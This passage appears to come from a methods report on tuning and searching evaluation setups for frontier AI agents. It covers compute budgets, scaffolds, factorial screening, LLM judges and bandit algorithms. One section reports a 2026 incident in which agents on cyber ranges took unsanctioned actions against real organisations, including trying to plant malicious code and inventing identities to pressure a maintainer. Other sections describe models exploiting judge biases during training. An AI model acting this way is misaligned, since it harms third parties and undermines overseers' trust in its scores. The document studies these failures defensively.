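McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared long and short runs across five benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran each of six models on 398 tasks, five times with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five times without, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. Fresh attempts helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answers a question without tools, and least on tasks where the model has to build something up over many steps, as in software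 engineering. So HealthBench's plateau applies to long runs, and spending money on separate attempts there can still raise the best score, provided that someone can tell which attempt is best.

Letting the model submit again within the same run helped on all five benchmarks. Telling it whether a submission was correct mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. Evaluators can easily get this setting wrong, because automatic correctness feedback is realistic for an attacker breaking into a system but much too generous for someone following a laboratory protocol.

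The best time to abandon a long run and start afresh can be measured too. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up code, where every submission gets a numerical score. They compared the agents' progress with what independent attempts would achieve. Among n + m attempts of the same quality, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m). On the Elo scale used in chess, that is a lead of

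400 × log10(n/m) points.

Making ten times as many independent attempts therefore adds 400 points on any task. Several agents gained faster than this early in a run, when they were building on their own work, but by the end all four gained more slowly, with results pooled across all the problems. Once an agent's rate falls and stays below 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the next token would add more points in a fresh run.

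On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues used that point to divide 100 million tokens into three sessions. This scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session and 355 higher than ten short ones, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The useful number of sessions will differ by task and model, but a few long pilot runs are enough to estimate it.

### Scaffolds and the model's own training

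Changing a scaffold takes engineering time as well as runs, and early evidence suggested that it often added little. In 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks. OpenAI had raised the success rate from about 5% to 30% by training the raw model to follow instructions and use tools. METR then added tools, adjusted the prompts and trained a second model to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This brought the rate to 38%, a gain that could be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve greatly on a model whose developer has already trained it well as an agent. But its agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, a hundredth of AISI's limit in 2026, so the tests showed little about what a scaffold could do in a long run.

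Starace found larger effects in the 2026 comparison of three scaffolds on GAIA. On the harder questions, with crashed runs counted as failures, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. After excluding runs spoiled by the software fault, this held among Anthropic's models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Anthropic's strongest model, Opus 4.7, had the largest gap of all.

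More expensive scaffolds were not reliably better. On the harder questions, the plain loop of thinking and acting averaged 22 tool calls, against about 6 for the planner followed by an executor. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the planner and executor was the most accurate combination on those questions, at 86%, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the planner-actor-rater team cost $1.20. But Haiku did badly with the planner and executor, getting only 23% of the easier questions right, 23 points below its best scaffold. All these runs had reasoning switched off, so the gaps could be different in the setups people normally use.

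Starace also summarises two larger studies from 2026. Ndzomga compared 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the systems' ranking fairly stable. Gringras made 62,808 runs on safety benchmarks and found that the scaffold had little effect on measured safety as long as the question format stayed the same. Trying several scaffolds may therefore be a better use of money when measuring capability than when measuring propensity. Since nobody can predict which scaffold will suit a new model, it makes sense to try two or three on a sample of tasks before spending much on prompts for any one.

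### Screening several settings at once

Changing one setting at a time from a baseline can mislead, as the Astra results showed. Here is a made-up case:

| | Small token budget | Large token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20% | 25% |
| With the tool | 20% | 45% |

The tool alone adds nothing and the larger budget alone adds 5 points, so an evaluator who tested each separately would drop the tool and report 25%. Together they add 25 points. Perhaps the tool produces so much output that the model runs out of tokens before it can use the results. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one setting depends on another. Keeping each improvement before trying the next would find this combination only if the evaluator raised the budget first, because an evaluator who began with the tool would see no gain and discard it.

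A full factorial design tests every combination of settings, so six settings with two levels each require 2^6 = 64 configurations. A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset, in this case 16. Each setting's two levels are labelled − and +. For example, the settings could be search tool (absent or present), token budget (5 million or 50 million), scaffold (a plain loop or a planner), prompt (short or detailed), reasoning effort (low or high) and memory (written notes or condensed history). The 16 configurations cover every combination of the first four settings. Multiplying signs gives the levels of the other two, so reasoning effort is tool × budget × scaffold, and memory is budget × scaffold × prompt.

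| | Tool | Budget | Scaffold | Prompt | Reasoning | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | + | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | − | + |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | + | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | + |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | − | + | − |
| 9 | − | − | − | + | − | + |
| 10 | + | − | − | + | + | + |
| 11 | − | + | − | + | + | − |
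| 12 | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| 13 | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| 14 | + | − | + | + | − | − |
| 15 | − | + | + | + | − | + |
| 16 | + | + | + | + | + | + |

The average effect of a setting is the mean score of the eight configurations with a plus in its column, less the mean score of the eight with a minus. Every run contributes to all six estimates, which makes them more precise. Testing the baseline and six single changes with the same total number of runs would give a standard error almost twice as large for each effect. At AISI's average of $10 a run, 16 configurations on 100 tasks cost $16,000, and all 64 would cost $64,000.

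Testing only some of the configurations makes some interactions impossible to tell apart. In every row, the product of the tool and budget signs equals the product of the scaffold and reasoning signs. These two interactions are confounded, so if the results show an effect, the evaluator can't tell which pair caused it. The 15 possible pairs fall into seven groups of two or three, and the design cannot separate the pairs within a group. The average effects of single settings are confounded only with interactions among three or more settings, which are usually smaller. The evaluator can often settle a doubtful case by running four more configurations that hold the scaffold and reasoning constant and try each combination of tool and budget.

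The evaluator can simplify the design by hiding the token limit from the model. Long runs then also give the results for smaller budgets, so the budget need not be one of the six settings. The other five fit into 16 configurations if the sign of the fifth equals the product of the signs of the first four, and no two pairwise interactions are then confounded with each other. All 16 configurations have to run at the large budget, which uses more tokens, but the evaluator also sees how every setting interacts with the budget.

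Screening can fail when the tasks are too hard. If a model scores 0% in all 16 configurations, the evaluator learns nothing about any setting, and dangerous-capability tasks are often that hard. Somewhat easier tasks of the same kind will show which settings matter, but the evaluator then has to assume that the same settings matter for the hard ones.

### More configurations, more tasks or more repeats

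A fixed number of runs can go to more configurations, more tasks or more repeats of each task. For one configuration tested on m tasks with r repeats each, the variance of the average score is

V/m + W/(mr),

where V is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Repeats reduce only the second term. Suppose the model solves half the tasks 10% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, so that V is 0.09 and W is 0.15. With 500 runs, the standard error is 6.9 points for 20 tasks repeated 25 times, 3.5 points for 100 tasks repeated 5 times, and 2.2 points for 500 tasks attempted once.

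Spending the budget on new tasks is therefore better than spending it on repeats for estimating an average, if the evaluator has new tasks available. Tasks that would take an expert days are expensive to write, so repeats may be the only option. Repeats are also needed to find out whether a model can ever do a particular task. If it succeeds 5% of the time, five attempts will all fail in 77% of cases.

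Comparing configurations is easier than measuring a single one because they can all attempt the same tasks. A hard task lowers every score, so subtracting one configuration's score from another's cancels most of the variation between tasks. In a factorial design, each configuration needs few runs because each estimate averages over eight configurations. An evaluator can reasonably start with many configurations and one attempt per task, then run more attempts for the few that are still competitive.

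### Settings that are unsafe to open

Some settings can hurt people outside the test. In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on cyber ranges with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off, to see the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond their task in 10 of the 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

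AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of its security alert and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume, after AISI tightened internet access, added monitoring during runs and revised how it designs evaluations.

One cause was that AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not reconsidered the risk as models improved. Another, in some runs, was a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by the intended route. An automated search will also generate faulty configurations, and may run thousands of them before anyone reads a transcript. Evaluators can supply tools from a local copy and leave the open internet out of the configuration space. The score then doesn't cover an attacker who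 has internet access, and evaluators should state this when they publish the result.

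## Choosing what the search should maximise when success cannot be graded automatically

An adaptive search is designed to raise a number, called its objective. In a hacking test, the objective can be the share of runs in which the agent finds a hidden piece of text, known as a flag, and a program can check each run instantly. For a coding task, the evaluator can run the code against a set of tests. No such check exists for a laboratory protocol, a message meant to change voters' minds or a plan that would take months to carry out. Testing these in practice may be slow, dangerous or illegal, so the evaluator has to pick a substitute for real success. The search will raise the substitute whether or not real success rises with it.

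Sometimes a program can still check part of the task. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, covers pieces of a longer project, such as writing code for a laboratory robot. It recommends automatic grading where possible, then a validated model as grader, and human scoring only as a last resort, with a rubric that leaves little room for interpretation. But a model that can do each piece may still be unable to combine them.

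### Substitutes for real success

Milestones give partial credit for each step an agent or person completes. They help most when full success is rare, because a search has no basis for choosing between configurations that all score zero. On AISI's 32-step corporate network, for example, a search could rank a configuration that averages 10 steps above one that averages 5, long before either completes all 32. Milestones take little effort to record when software can log them, and more when somebody has to observe laboratory work.

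A laboratory trial shows how counting milestones can mislead. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus. Half had the internet and half had the internet plus leading AI models. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, yet only 4 of its 77 members completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet-only group. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out that AI helped. In a pooled estimate, the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet-only group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A search that counted milestones would favour configurations that get more people through the early steps, even if everyone then got stuck in the same place.

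Expert-written rubrics list what a good answer should contain and how much each item is worth. Writing them takes specialists' time, but the evaluator can then reuse them for every attempt. The main danger is that adding up the items can give a high score to an answer that would fail. Suppose a protocol has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. Its average rubric score is 90%, but only 12% of its protocols would work (0.9^20). Another model that always gets 19 steps right and always fails the last would score 95% and never succeed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of planning for a biological attack in which experts gave credit for sequences of steps as well as individual ones. That reduces the problem, but the weights are still a matter of judgement, and changing them can change which configuration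 scores highest.

Harmless proxy tasks resemble the dangerous task without its risks, like the virus in Hong and colleagues' trial. They also let an evaluator measure skill when a model would refuse the real request. But a proxy may require different skills from the real task. One part of the LAB-Bench biology benchmark asks models to find errors that its developers inserted into published protocols. Epoch AI points out that these errors may not resemble real ones, and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. A search on this benchmark might therefore find prompts that improve proofreading but not the skills an attacker needs.

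Pairwise preferences come from showing a grader two answers and asking which is better. This is often easier than scoring each answer, but it only ranks them. The better of two useless answers still wins, so a search can improve its win rate without producing anything that works. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of grading, since 50 candidates make 1,225 pairs.

Experts often disagree about which of two research reports is better. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts comparing the same pair of reports agreed 58% of the time, while a judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. There were only 10 pairs, and the range for the judge was 54% to 80%. The order of the answers can also sway a judge. When *Ideation Arena* (2026) swapped the order of research proposals, ten of the eleven judges kept their verdict in 70.6% to 92.5% of cases, but GPT-4o did so in only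 45%. An evaluator should therefore ask for a verdict in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie.

Human trials come closest to measuring real success, but they are far too slow to guide a search. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. Low completion rates also make small trials uninformative. If AI raised completion from 6.6% to 15%, a trial would need roughly 210 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

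Trials can also understate what a model can do, because the results depend partly on how well participants use it. In the laboratory trial, about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images might have helped with troubleshooting. Trials are most useful for checking the cheaper tests used in their place. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%, a much clearer benefit than in the laboratory trial. AISI grades short biology answers largely automatically, but for a full assessment it would always add longer tasks or randomised trials.

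### How well judges agree with experts

A judge can apply a rubric thousands of times cheaply, so most searches without an automatic check will depend on one. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with human graders on four kinds of task. Doctoral-level biologists graded the first two, which were answers to 48 questions about a hazardous biology topic and logs of 70 runs in which agents tried to order DNA. The other two were responses to harmful requests and persuasive essays by school students. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the grading scale.

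| Grader | Biology answers | DNA-ordering runs | Harmful requests | Persuasive essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, original rubric | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1, optimised prompt | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 | 20.2 |
| Non-expert people | 18.7 | – | – | 15.9 |

With the original rubric, GPT-4.1 did at least as well as the non-experts and cost less than a thousandth as much. However, there were only three non-experts per task, and the difference on biology was not statistically significant after allowing for differences between individual graders. Software that rewrote the judge's prompt to reduce its error on AI-written practice answers made the judge much worse on three of the four tasks, probably because the practice answers were unlike the real ones. On the DNA runs, four of the five judge models ended up with exactly the same error, which suggests they were giving every run the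 same grade.

These results may overstate how well judges would grade current models. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the biology answers, and a stronger model's mistakes would be harder to spot. The essay grades also measure writing quality, which is a poor guide to whether an essay changed anyone's mind.

In other studies, agreement between judges and experts depends on what the judge has to assess. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how agents respond to cyberattacks. Its judges' scores correlated at 0.96 with those of a single security expert using a detailed rubric, and were within one point on 98% of checkpoints. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts and a judge assessed how well agents designed experiments. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.41 and 0.54, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.73. Judges seem to do better at checking for specific items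 than at assessing reasoning, although the uncertainty ranges in *Beyond Accuracy* overlapped.

Average scores can hide disagreement about individual attempts. For the laboratory tasks in *LabCompiler* (2026), the judges' average score differed from that of blinded experts by less than two percentage points. That is reassuring for estimating an average, but a judge that passes ten bad protocols and fails ten good ones has an average error of zero. A search depends on the judge being right about the few highest-scoring attempts.

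### When real successes are rare

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a dangerous task and 10 are real successes. A judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly passes 2% of failures.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Real failures | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

The judge gives the right verdict almost 98% of the time, but only 9 of the 209 attempts it passes are real successes, or about 4%. If p is the true success rate of a configuration, r the share of successes that the judge passes and f the share of failures that it passes, the configuration's score is

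score = rp + f(1 − p) = f + (r − f)p.

Here p is 0.1% and the score is 2.09%. A configuration that succeeds five times as often would score 2.44%. Another that never succeeds, but whose failures are slightly more convincing, so that f is 3%, would score 3%, and the search would choose it. When success is this rare, small differences in f affect the score more than large differences in p, so a search that maximises the score selects for the judge's errors.

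If r and f were the same for every configuration, a poor judge would still rank the configurations correctly, because the score would rise with p. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that weak judges can recover the true ranking from pass/fail grades under mild assumptions, but not from grades with three or more levels. This is a reason to ask a judge for pass/fail verdicts.

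In a fixed suite, the evaluator can measure r and f by having experts grade a sample, and then correct the score:

p = (score − f) / (r − f).

This correction fails in a search, because the search tries hundreds of configurations and keeps the highest-scoring ones, which tend to have a high f. If it then builds new configurations from those, f rises again, and the value that the experts measured at the start no longer applies. Choosing the highest of many scores also favours lucky ones. Rerunning the chosen configurations can reveal luck, but it would not reveal the judge's errors if the same judge scored the new runs, because it would repeat them.

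### Experiments on judge exploitation

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this happening in a search over prompts. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily when it graded an agent's explanations. The prompt optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with meaningless boilerplate full of those words, and the scores rose. Tuning the judge did not reliably fix the problem. Its verdicts matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full suite of 54.

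The gap between a judge's approval and actual correctness is easier to measure on problems with known answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers accepted by a judge that did not see the correct ones. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the average gain in accuracy on held-out problems never exceeded 4 percentage points, while the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. In a typical error, the judge accepted a fluent solution in which every step was right except the final sum.

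Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge caused that model's lack of progress. The smaller model made no detectable progress with either reward. Better judges were fooled less, while the weakest were fooled quickly. After about 20 training steps, or 1,300 answers, one of the weakest was accepting half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. Training changes a model more than a new prompt does, so a prompt search may take longer to fool a judge this much, but many searches will involve more than 1,300 runs.

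Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge to find out which are easiest to exploit, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478 of training, while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The model soonest exploited features that often appeared in good answers anyway, so evaluators should be especially suspicious of features such as length and technical detail, which usually accompany quality.

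A better judge helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions. At regular intervals, three stronger judges that played no part in training checked the rubric items for which the training judge had newly started giving credit. With a weak training judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. A common mistake was to give credit for an item that asked for two things when the answer contained only one.

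Even the strong judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate. Accuracy matters more than completeness in a laboratory protocol, where one wrong quantity in an otherwise thorough answer can ruin the work.

### Checking the judge while the search runs

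The simplest precaution is to keep a second judge out of the search and use it only to check the leading candidates. This helps more if the two judges make different mistakes. Suppose both have the error rates in the example above. If their errors are independent, about 8 real successes and 4 failures pass both judges, so two-thirds of those are real. If the second judge instead passes half of the 200 failures that the first wrongly passed, about 8 real successes and 100 failures pass both, so only 7% are real.

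The two judges will probably share some mistakes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the kinds of mistake were nearly the same. The second judge should therefore come from a different model family and answer a different question, such as whether the protocol would work, without seeing the rubric. The evaluator also has to use it sparingly, because if the search keeps discarding candidates that the second judge rejects, it will begin to exploit that judge as well.

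Experts should read some of the top candidates during the search, while there is still time to change the objective. In the example, an expert who read only the attempts that the judge passed would find about one real success in every 23, compared with one in every 1,000 without the judge. A judge can therefore be a very good filter even if it makes a terrible objective. The expert should also read a few randomly chosen attempts that the judge rejected, to learn what the judge misses.

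Reading complete transcripts can reveal how an agent got a high score. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents could open files containing earlier evaluation results and read the answers. A judge given only the final answer cannot detect this.

Evaluators can also test the judge before the search begins. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that generates cases where a given judge and rubric are likely to fail.

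AISI has a statistical framework for finding out where a judge and experts differ. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit one model to all the grades, from judges and people alike. For a scale from 1 to 10, they assume that each answer has an underlying score φ and that a set of cut-off points turns φ into a grade. A simple version for comparing two AI models is

φ = β0 + β1·grader + β2·model + β3·(grader × model),

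where "grader" is +1 for the judge and −1 for the expert, and "model" is +1 for one AI model and −1 for the other. The general gap between judge and expert is 2β1, so a positive β1 means that the judge is more lenient. β2 measures the difference in quality between the AI models, and β3 shows whether the judge favours one of them more than the expert does. Adding the length of each answer tests for a preference for long answers. Adding individual questions shows whether disagreement is random or concentrated on certain questions, which a single agreement figure can't reveal.

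The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful when there are few expert grades. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate it on simulated data, so their examples do not show how biased real judges are. To apply the framework to a search, an evaluator could replace "model" with the search round. If the judge becomes more lenient than the experts in later rounds, the search is probably exploiting the judge.

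### Correcting a cheap judge with a few expert grades

An evaluator can also combine the two kinds of grade into one estimate. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use a cheap "weak rater" on every attempt and an expensive "strong rater" on some. Write G for the weak rater's grade of attempt t, H for the strong rater's, and π for the probability of sending that attempt to the strong rater. Let ξ be 1 if the attempt is sent and 0 if not. The estimated success rate over T attempts is

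θ̂ = (1/T) Σ [G + (H − G) ξ/π].

Each attempt starts with the judge's grade. If an expert also grades it, the formula adds the expert's correction, divided by the attempt's chance of being checked. An attempt with a 5% chance represents 20 like it, so its correction counts 20 times. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as every attempt has some chance of being checked.

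The best share to check depends on costs and errors. If the evaluator chooses attempts purely at random, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best probability is

π = √[(c_G/c_H) × E/(V − E)],

where c_G and c_H are the costs of the two kinds of grade, E is the judge's average squared error and V is the variance of the expert grades. If E is at least V × c_H/(c_H + c_G), the judge is no help and experts should grade everything.

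Suppose half of all attempts succeed, the judge is right 90% of the time, and its grades cost a thousandth as much as an expert's. Then V is 0.25, E is 0.1, and the evaluator should send 2.6% of attempts to experts. This gives the same precision as expert grading alone for about 43% of the cost.

The result is very different when successes are rare. In the example with 10 successes in 10,000, E is about 0.020 and V is only 0.001. The judge is right far more often than in the previous case, but it is useless with random checks, and the evaluator would do better to pay experts for every grade.

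The solution is to choose which attempts to check. Almost all the judge's errors are among the 209 attempts it passed. The optimal rule is to check each attempt with a probability proportional to the judge's typical error on attempts of that kind, up to a maximum of 1. At the same costs, experts should grade all 209 and about 5% of the rest, or about 700 attempts in total. This gives the same precision as expert grading alone for about a fifth of the cost.

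The estimate can still be far from the true rate on any one occasion. The experts confirm the 9 successes that the judge passed. There is a 95% chance that they don't check the one it missed, which gives an estimate of 0.09%. There is a 5% chance that they do check it, and because it then counts 20 times, the estimate is 0.29%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to the true rate, 0.10%.

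Angelopoulos and colleagues used real head-to-head comparisons from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. For a typical error of 5 percentage points, choosing which comparisons the strong rater checked cut the budget to about 40% of what the strong rater alone would have needed. On a subset containing only the easiest and hardest cases for the weak rater, the figure was about 50%. The strong rater in these tests was another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the savings may be different with human experts. The savings also relied on settings learned from comparisons between other models. An evaluator without similar earlier data must first pay for expert grades (200 in these tests), which reduces the savings.

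A search can maximise the corrected estimate, but experts must then grade answers from every configuration, because corrections measured on one configuration's answers may not fit another's. This quickly becomes expensive. It makes more sense to use the judge's uncorrected scores to narrow hundreds of configurations to perhaps ten, and spend the expert budget on those.

### Deciding whether to search at all

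Searching on a substitute and confirming with experts is a good plan if the substitute ranks configurations roughly as experts would and somebody can check the finalists. To test the ranking, an evaluator could run a pilot that collects 50 attempts from each of eight very different configurations and has both the judge and experts grade all 400. At an illustrative $50 per expert grade, this costs $20,000. If the configurations the judge scores highest get low grades from experts, searching on the judge's scores would widen the disagreement. If the rankings agree, they have to be compared again after a round or two of search, because the pilot contains no answers from configurations selected for high judge scores. Like a screening experiment, the pilot also needs a task easy enough for the model to complete sometimes.

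Evaluators should not search when nobody can check the finalists, because a high score would then be impossible to interpret. They also should not search when the answers themselves are dangerous. A successful search for better weapons protocols would leave the evaluator with thousands of them, with later ones more useful to anyone who stole them. For this kind of reason, Dev, Paskov and colleagues did not publish their biology questions, rubrics or answers.

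The alternative is to have experts design a handful of strong configurations in advance and spend most of the budget on grading. Long runs are a less attractive use of money here because extra tokens help less when a model gets little feedback on its work. At $50 a grade, $50,000 pays for experts to grade 100 attempts from each of ten configurations. Those ten may well miss the best configuration, but an expert will have checked every success the evaluator reports.

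## Allocating runs among a list of configurations with bandit algorithms

An evaluator with an objective and a list of configurations must decide how many runs to give each one. Equal shares are simple, but they use most of the runs on configurations that already looked poor after the first few. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different unknown rates, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. In an evaluation, each configuration is a machine and each successful run is a payout.

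### Simple regret

The gambler wants to win as much as possible while playing. An evaluator gains nothing from successes during testing, because a failed run costs the same as a successful one and only the final choice of configuration matters. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely-Armed and Continuous-Armed Bandits*, explain the difference with two kinds of trial. Doctors testing treatments for a severe disease should give the worse treatments to as few patients as possible. A company testing skin creams can try bad formulas freely, because only the one it sells matters.

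The evaluator is in the company's position, and the measure to minimise is simple regret. If μ* is the success rate of the best configuration on the list and μ_J is the true success rate of the one chosen, then

simple regret = μ* − μ_J.

If the best configuration succeeds 40% of the time and the evaluator picks one that succeeds 35% of the time, the simple regret is 5 percentage points. The gambler instead cares about cumulative regret, the total shortfall from μ* across all runs.

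The two goals conflict. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the better an algorithm's guarantee on cumulative regret, the worse its simple regret can be, because an algorithm that quickly abandons unpromising options will sometimes abandon the best one. Their proof relies on the case where the best option has not yet produced a success, a case that is common in dangerous-capability tests. The conflict matters most when there are very many runs. With small or moderate budgets, they found that algorithms designed to minimize cumulative regret can still beat dividing the runs equally.

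Nobody can calculate simple regret during a real search, since the true success rates are unknown. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) calls it an "unverifiable" measure. To compare algorithms, researchers first run every configuration on every question, then replay the search on the saved results.

### Successive halving

The simplest good method gives every configuration a few runs, discards the worse half, and repeats until one is left. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe this algorithm, successive halving, which other researchers had proposed two years earlier. It spends the same amount in every round. With a total of B runs and n configurations at the start, each of the m configurations left in a round gets

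B / (m × log2 n)

new runs, rounding log2 n up and the result down. With 64 configurations and 1,920 runs, there are six rounds of 320 runs:

| Round | Configurations | New runs each | Total runs each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 5 | 5 | 22.4 points |
| 2 | 32 | 10 | 15 | 12.9 points |
| 3 | 16 | 20 | 35 | 8.5 points |
| 4 | 8 | 40 | 75 | 5.8 points |
| 5 | 4 | 80 | 155 | 4.0 points |
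| 6 | 2 | 160 | 315 | 2.8 points |

The standard errors are for a configuration that succeeds half the time. Equal shares would give each configuration 30 runs and a standard error of 9.1 points. If the two best configurations were 10 points apart, the better one would score higher only about 78% of the time with equal shares, but more than 99% of the time with 315 runs each. The early rounds are very noisy, but a good configuration only has to finish in the top half of each.

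In *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this on 12 scaffolds for software tasks. Their version removes a fixed number of scaffolds each round and runs the rest on the same new tasks. At 40% of the cost of testing every scaffold on all 160 tasks, it chose scaffolds that averaged 65.3%, against 65.7% for the best available. It did better than dividing the budget equally among the scaffolds at every budget they tried, from 20% to 60% of the full cost.

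### When almost every run fails

Halving works badly if good configurations often score zero in the first round. A configuration that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of failing all five of its first-round runs.

Suppose only one of the 64 configurations ever succeeds, and the evaluator breaks ties at random. The table gives each method's chance of picking that configuration with at most 1,920 runs.

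| Success rate of the one that works | Halving, 5 runs each in round 1 | Halving, 14 runs each in round 1 | Equal shares, 30 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 48% | 64% | 79% |
| 2% | 29% | 37% | 46% |

Equal shares perform best in every row. Halving is good at separating the best configuration from close competitors, but here there are none, and a single success is enough to identify it. The evaluator mainly needs to avoid discarding that configuration before it succeeds.

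A longer first round is a reasonable compromise. Giving each configuration 14 runs uses 896 of the 1,920 runs and reduces the chance that a configuration with a 20% success rate scores zero to about 4%. The two finalists still get 210 runs each, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Rarer successes require a longer first round. For a configuration that succeeds 5% of the time, reducing the chance of scoring zero to 5% would take 59 runs per configuration, or 3,776 in total, which exceeds the 1,920 available. An evaluator who does not know how rare success will be can begin with equal shares and start halving only after several configurations have succeeded.

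Partial credit for milestones can separate configurations that never finish the task. If one configuration completes an average of 10 steps of an attack and another completes 5, with a standard deviation of 3 steps between runs, the first will have the higher average after five runs each more than 99% of the time. Because completing more steps does not always mean a better chance of finishing, scoring early rounds by partial credit and later ones by full success is safer than using partial credit throughout.

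Easier tasks also help. If a configuration that succeeds 20% of the time on the hard tasks succeeds 60% on easier ones, it has only a 1% chance of failing all five. But a 50-million-token budget doesn't help on a task that takes 2 million tokens, so a first round of short tasks could discard the configurations that do best on long ones. Partial credit on the real tasks avoids this problem and is the better choice if software can record the steps.

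### Upper confidence bounds

Halving never returns to a configuration it has discarded. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms keep every configuration available and give each one a bonus for uncertainty. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, use this score for configuration i:

U_i = s_i/n_i + √(a/n_i),

where n_i is the number of runs so far, s_i is the number of successes, and a controls how much the algorithm explores. The algorithm works as follows:

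1. Give every untested configuration an infinite score, so that each one gets a run.
2. Choose the configuration with the highest U and run it on a random task that it has not yet attempted.
3. Add 1 to n_i, add 1 to s_i if the run succeeded, and recalculate U_i.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then choose the configuration with the highest success rate, ignoring the bonus.

Suppose that a = 1 and that configuration A has succeeded in 12 of 20 runs and configuration B in 2 of 5. A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85, so B runs next even though its success rate is lower. If that run fails, B's score drops to 0.74 and A runs next.

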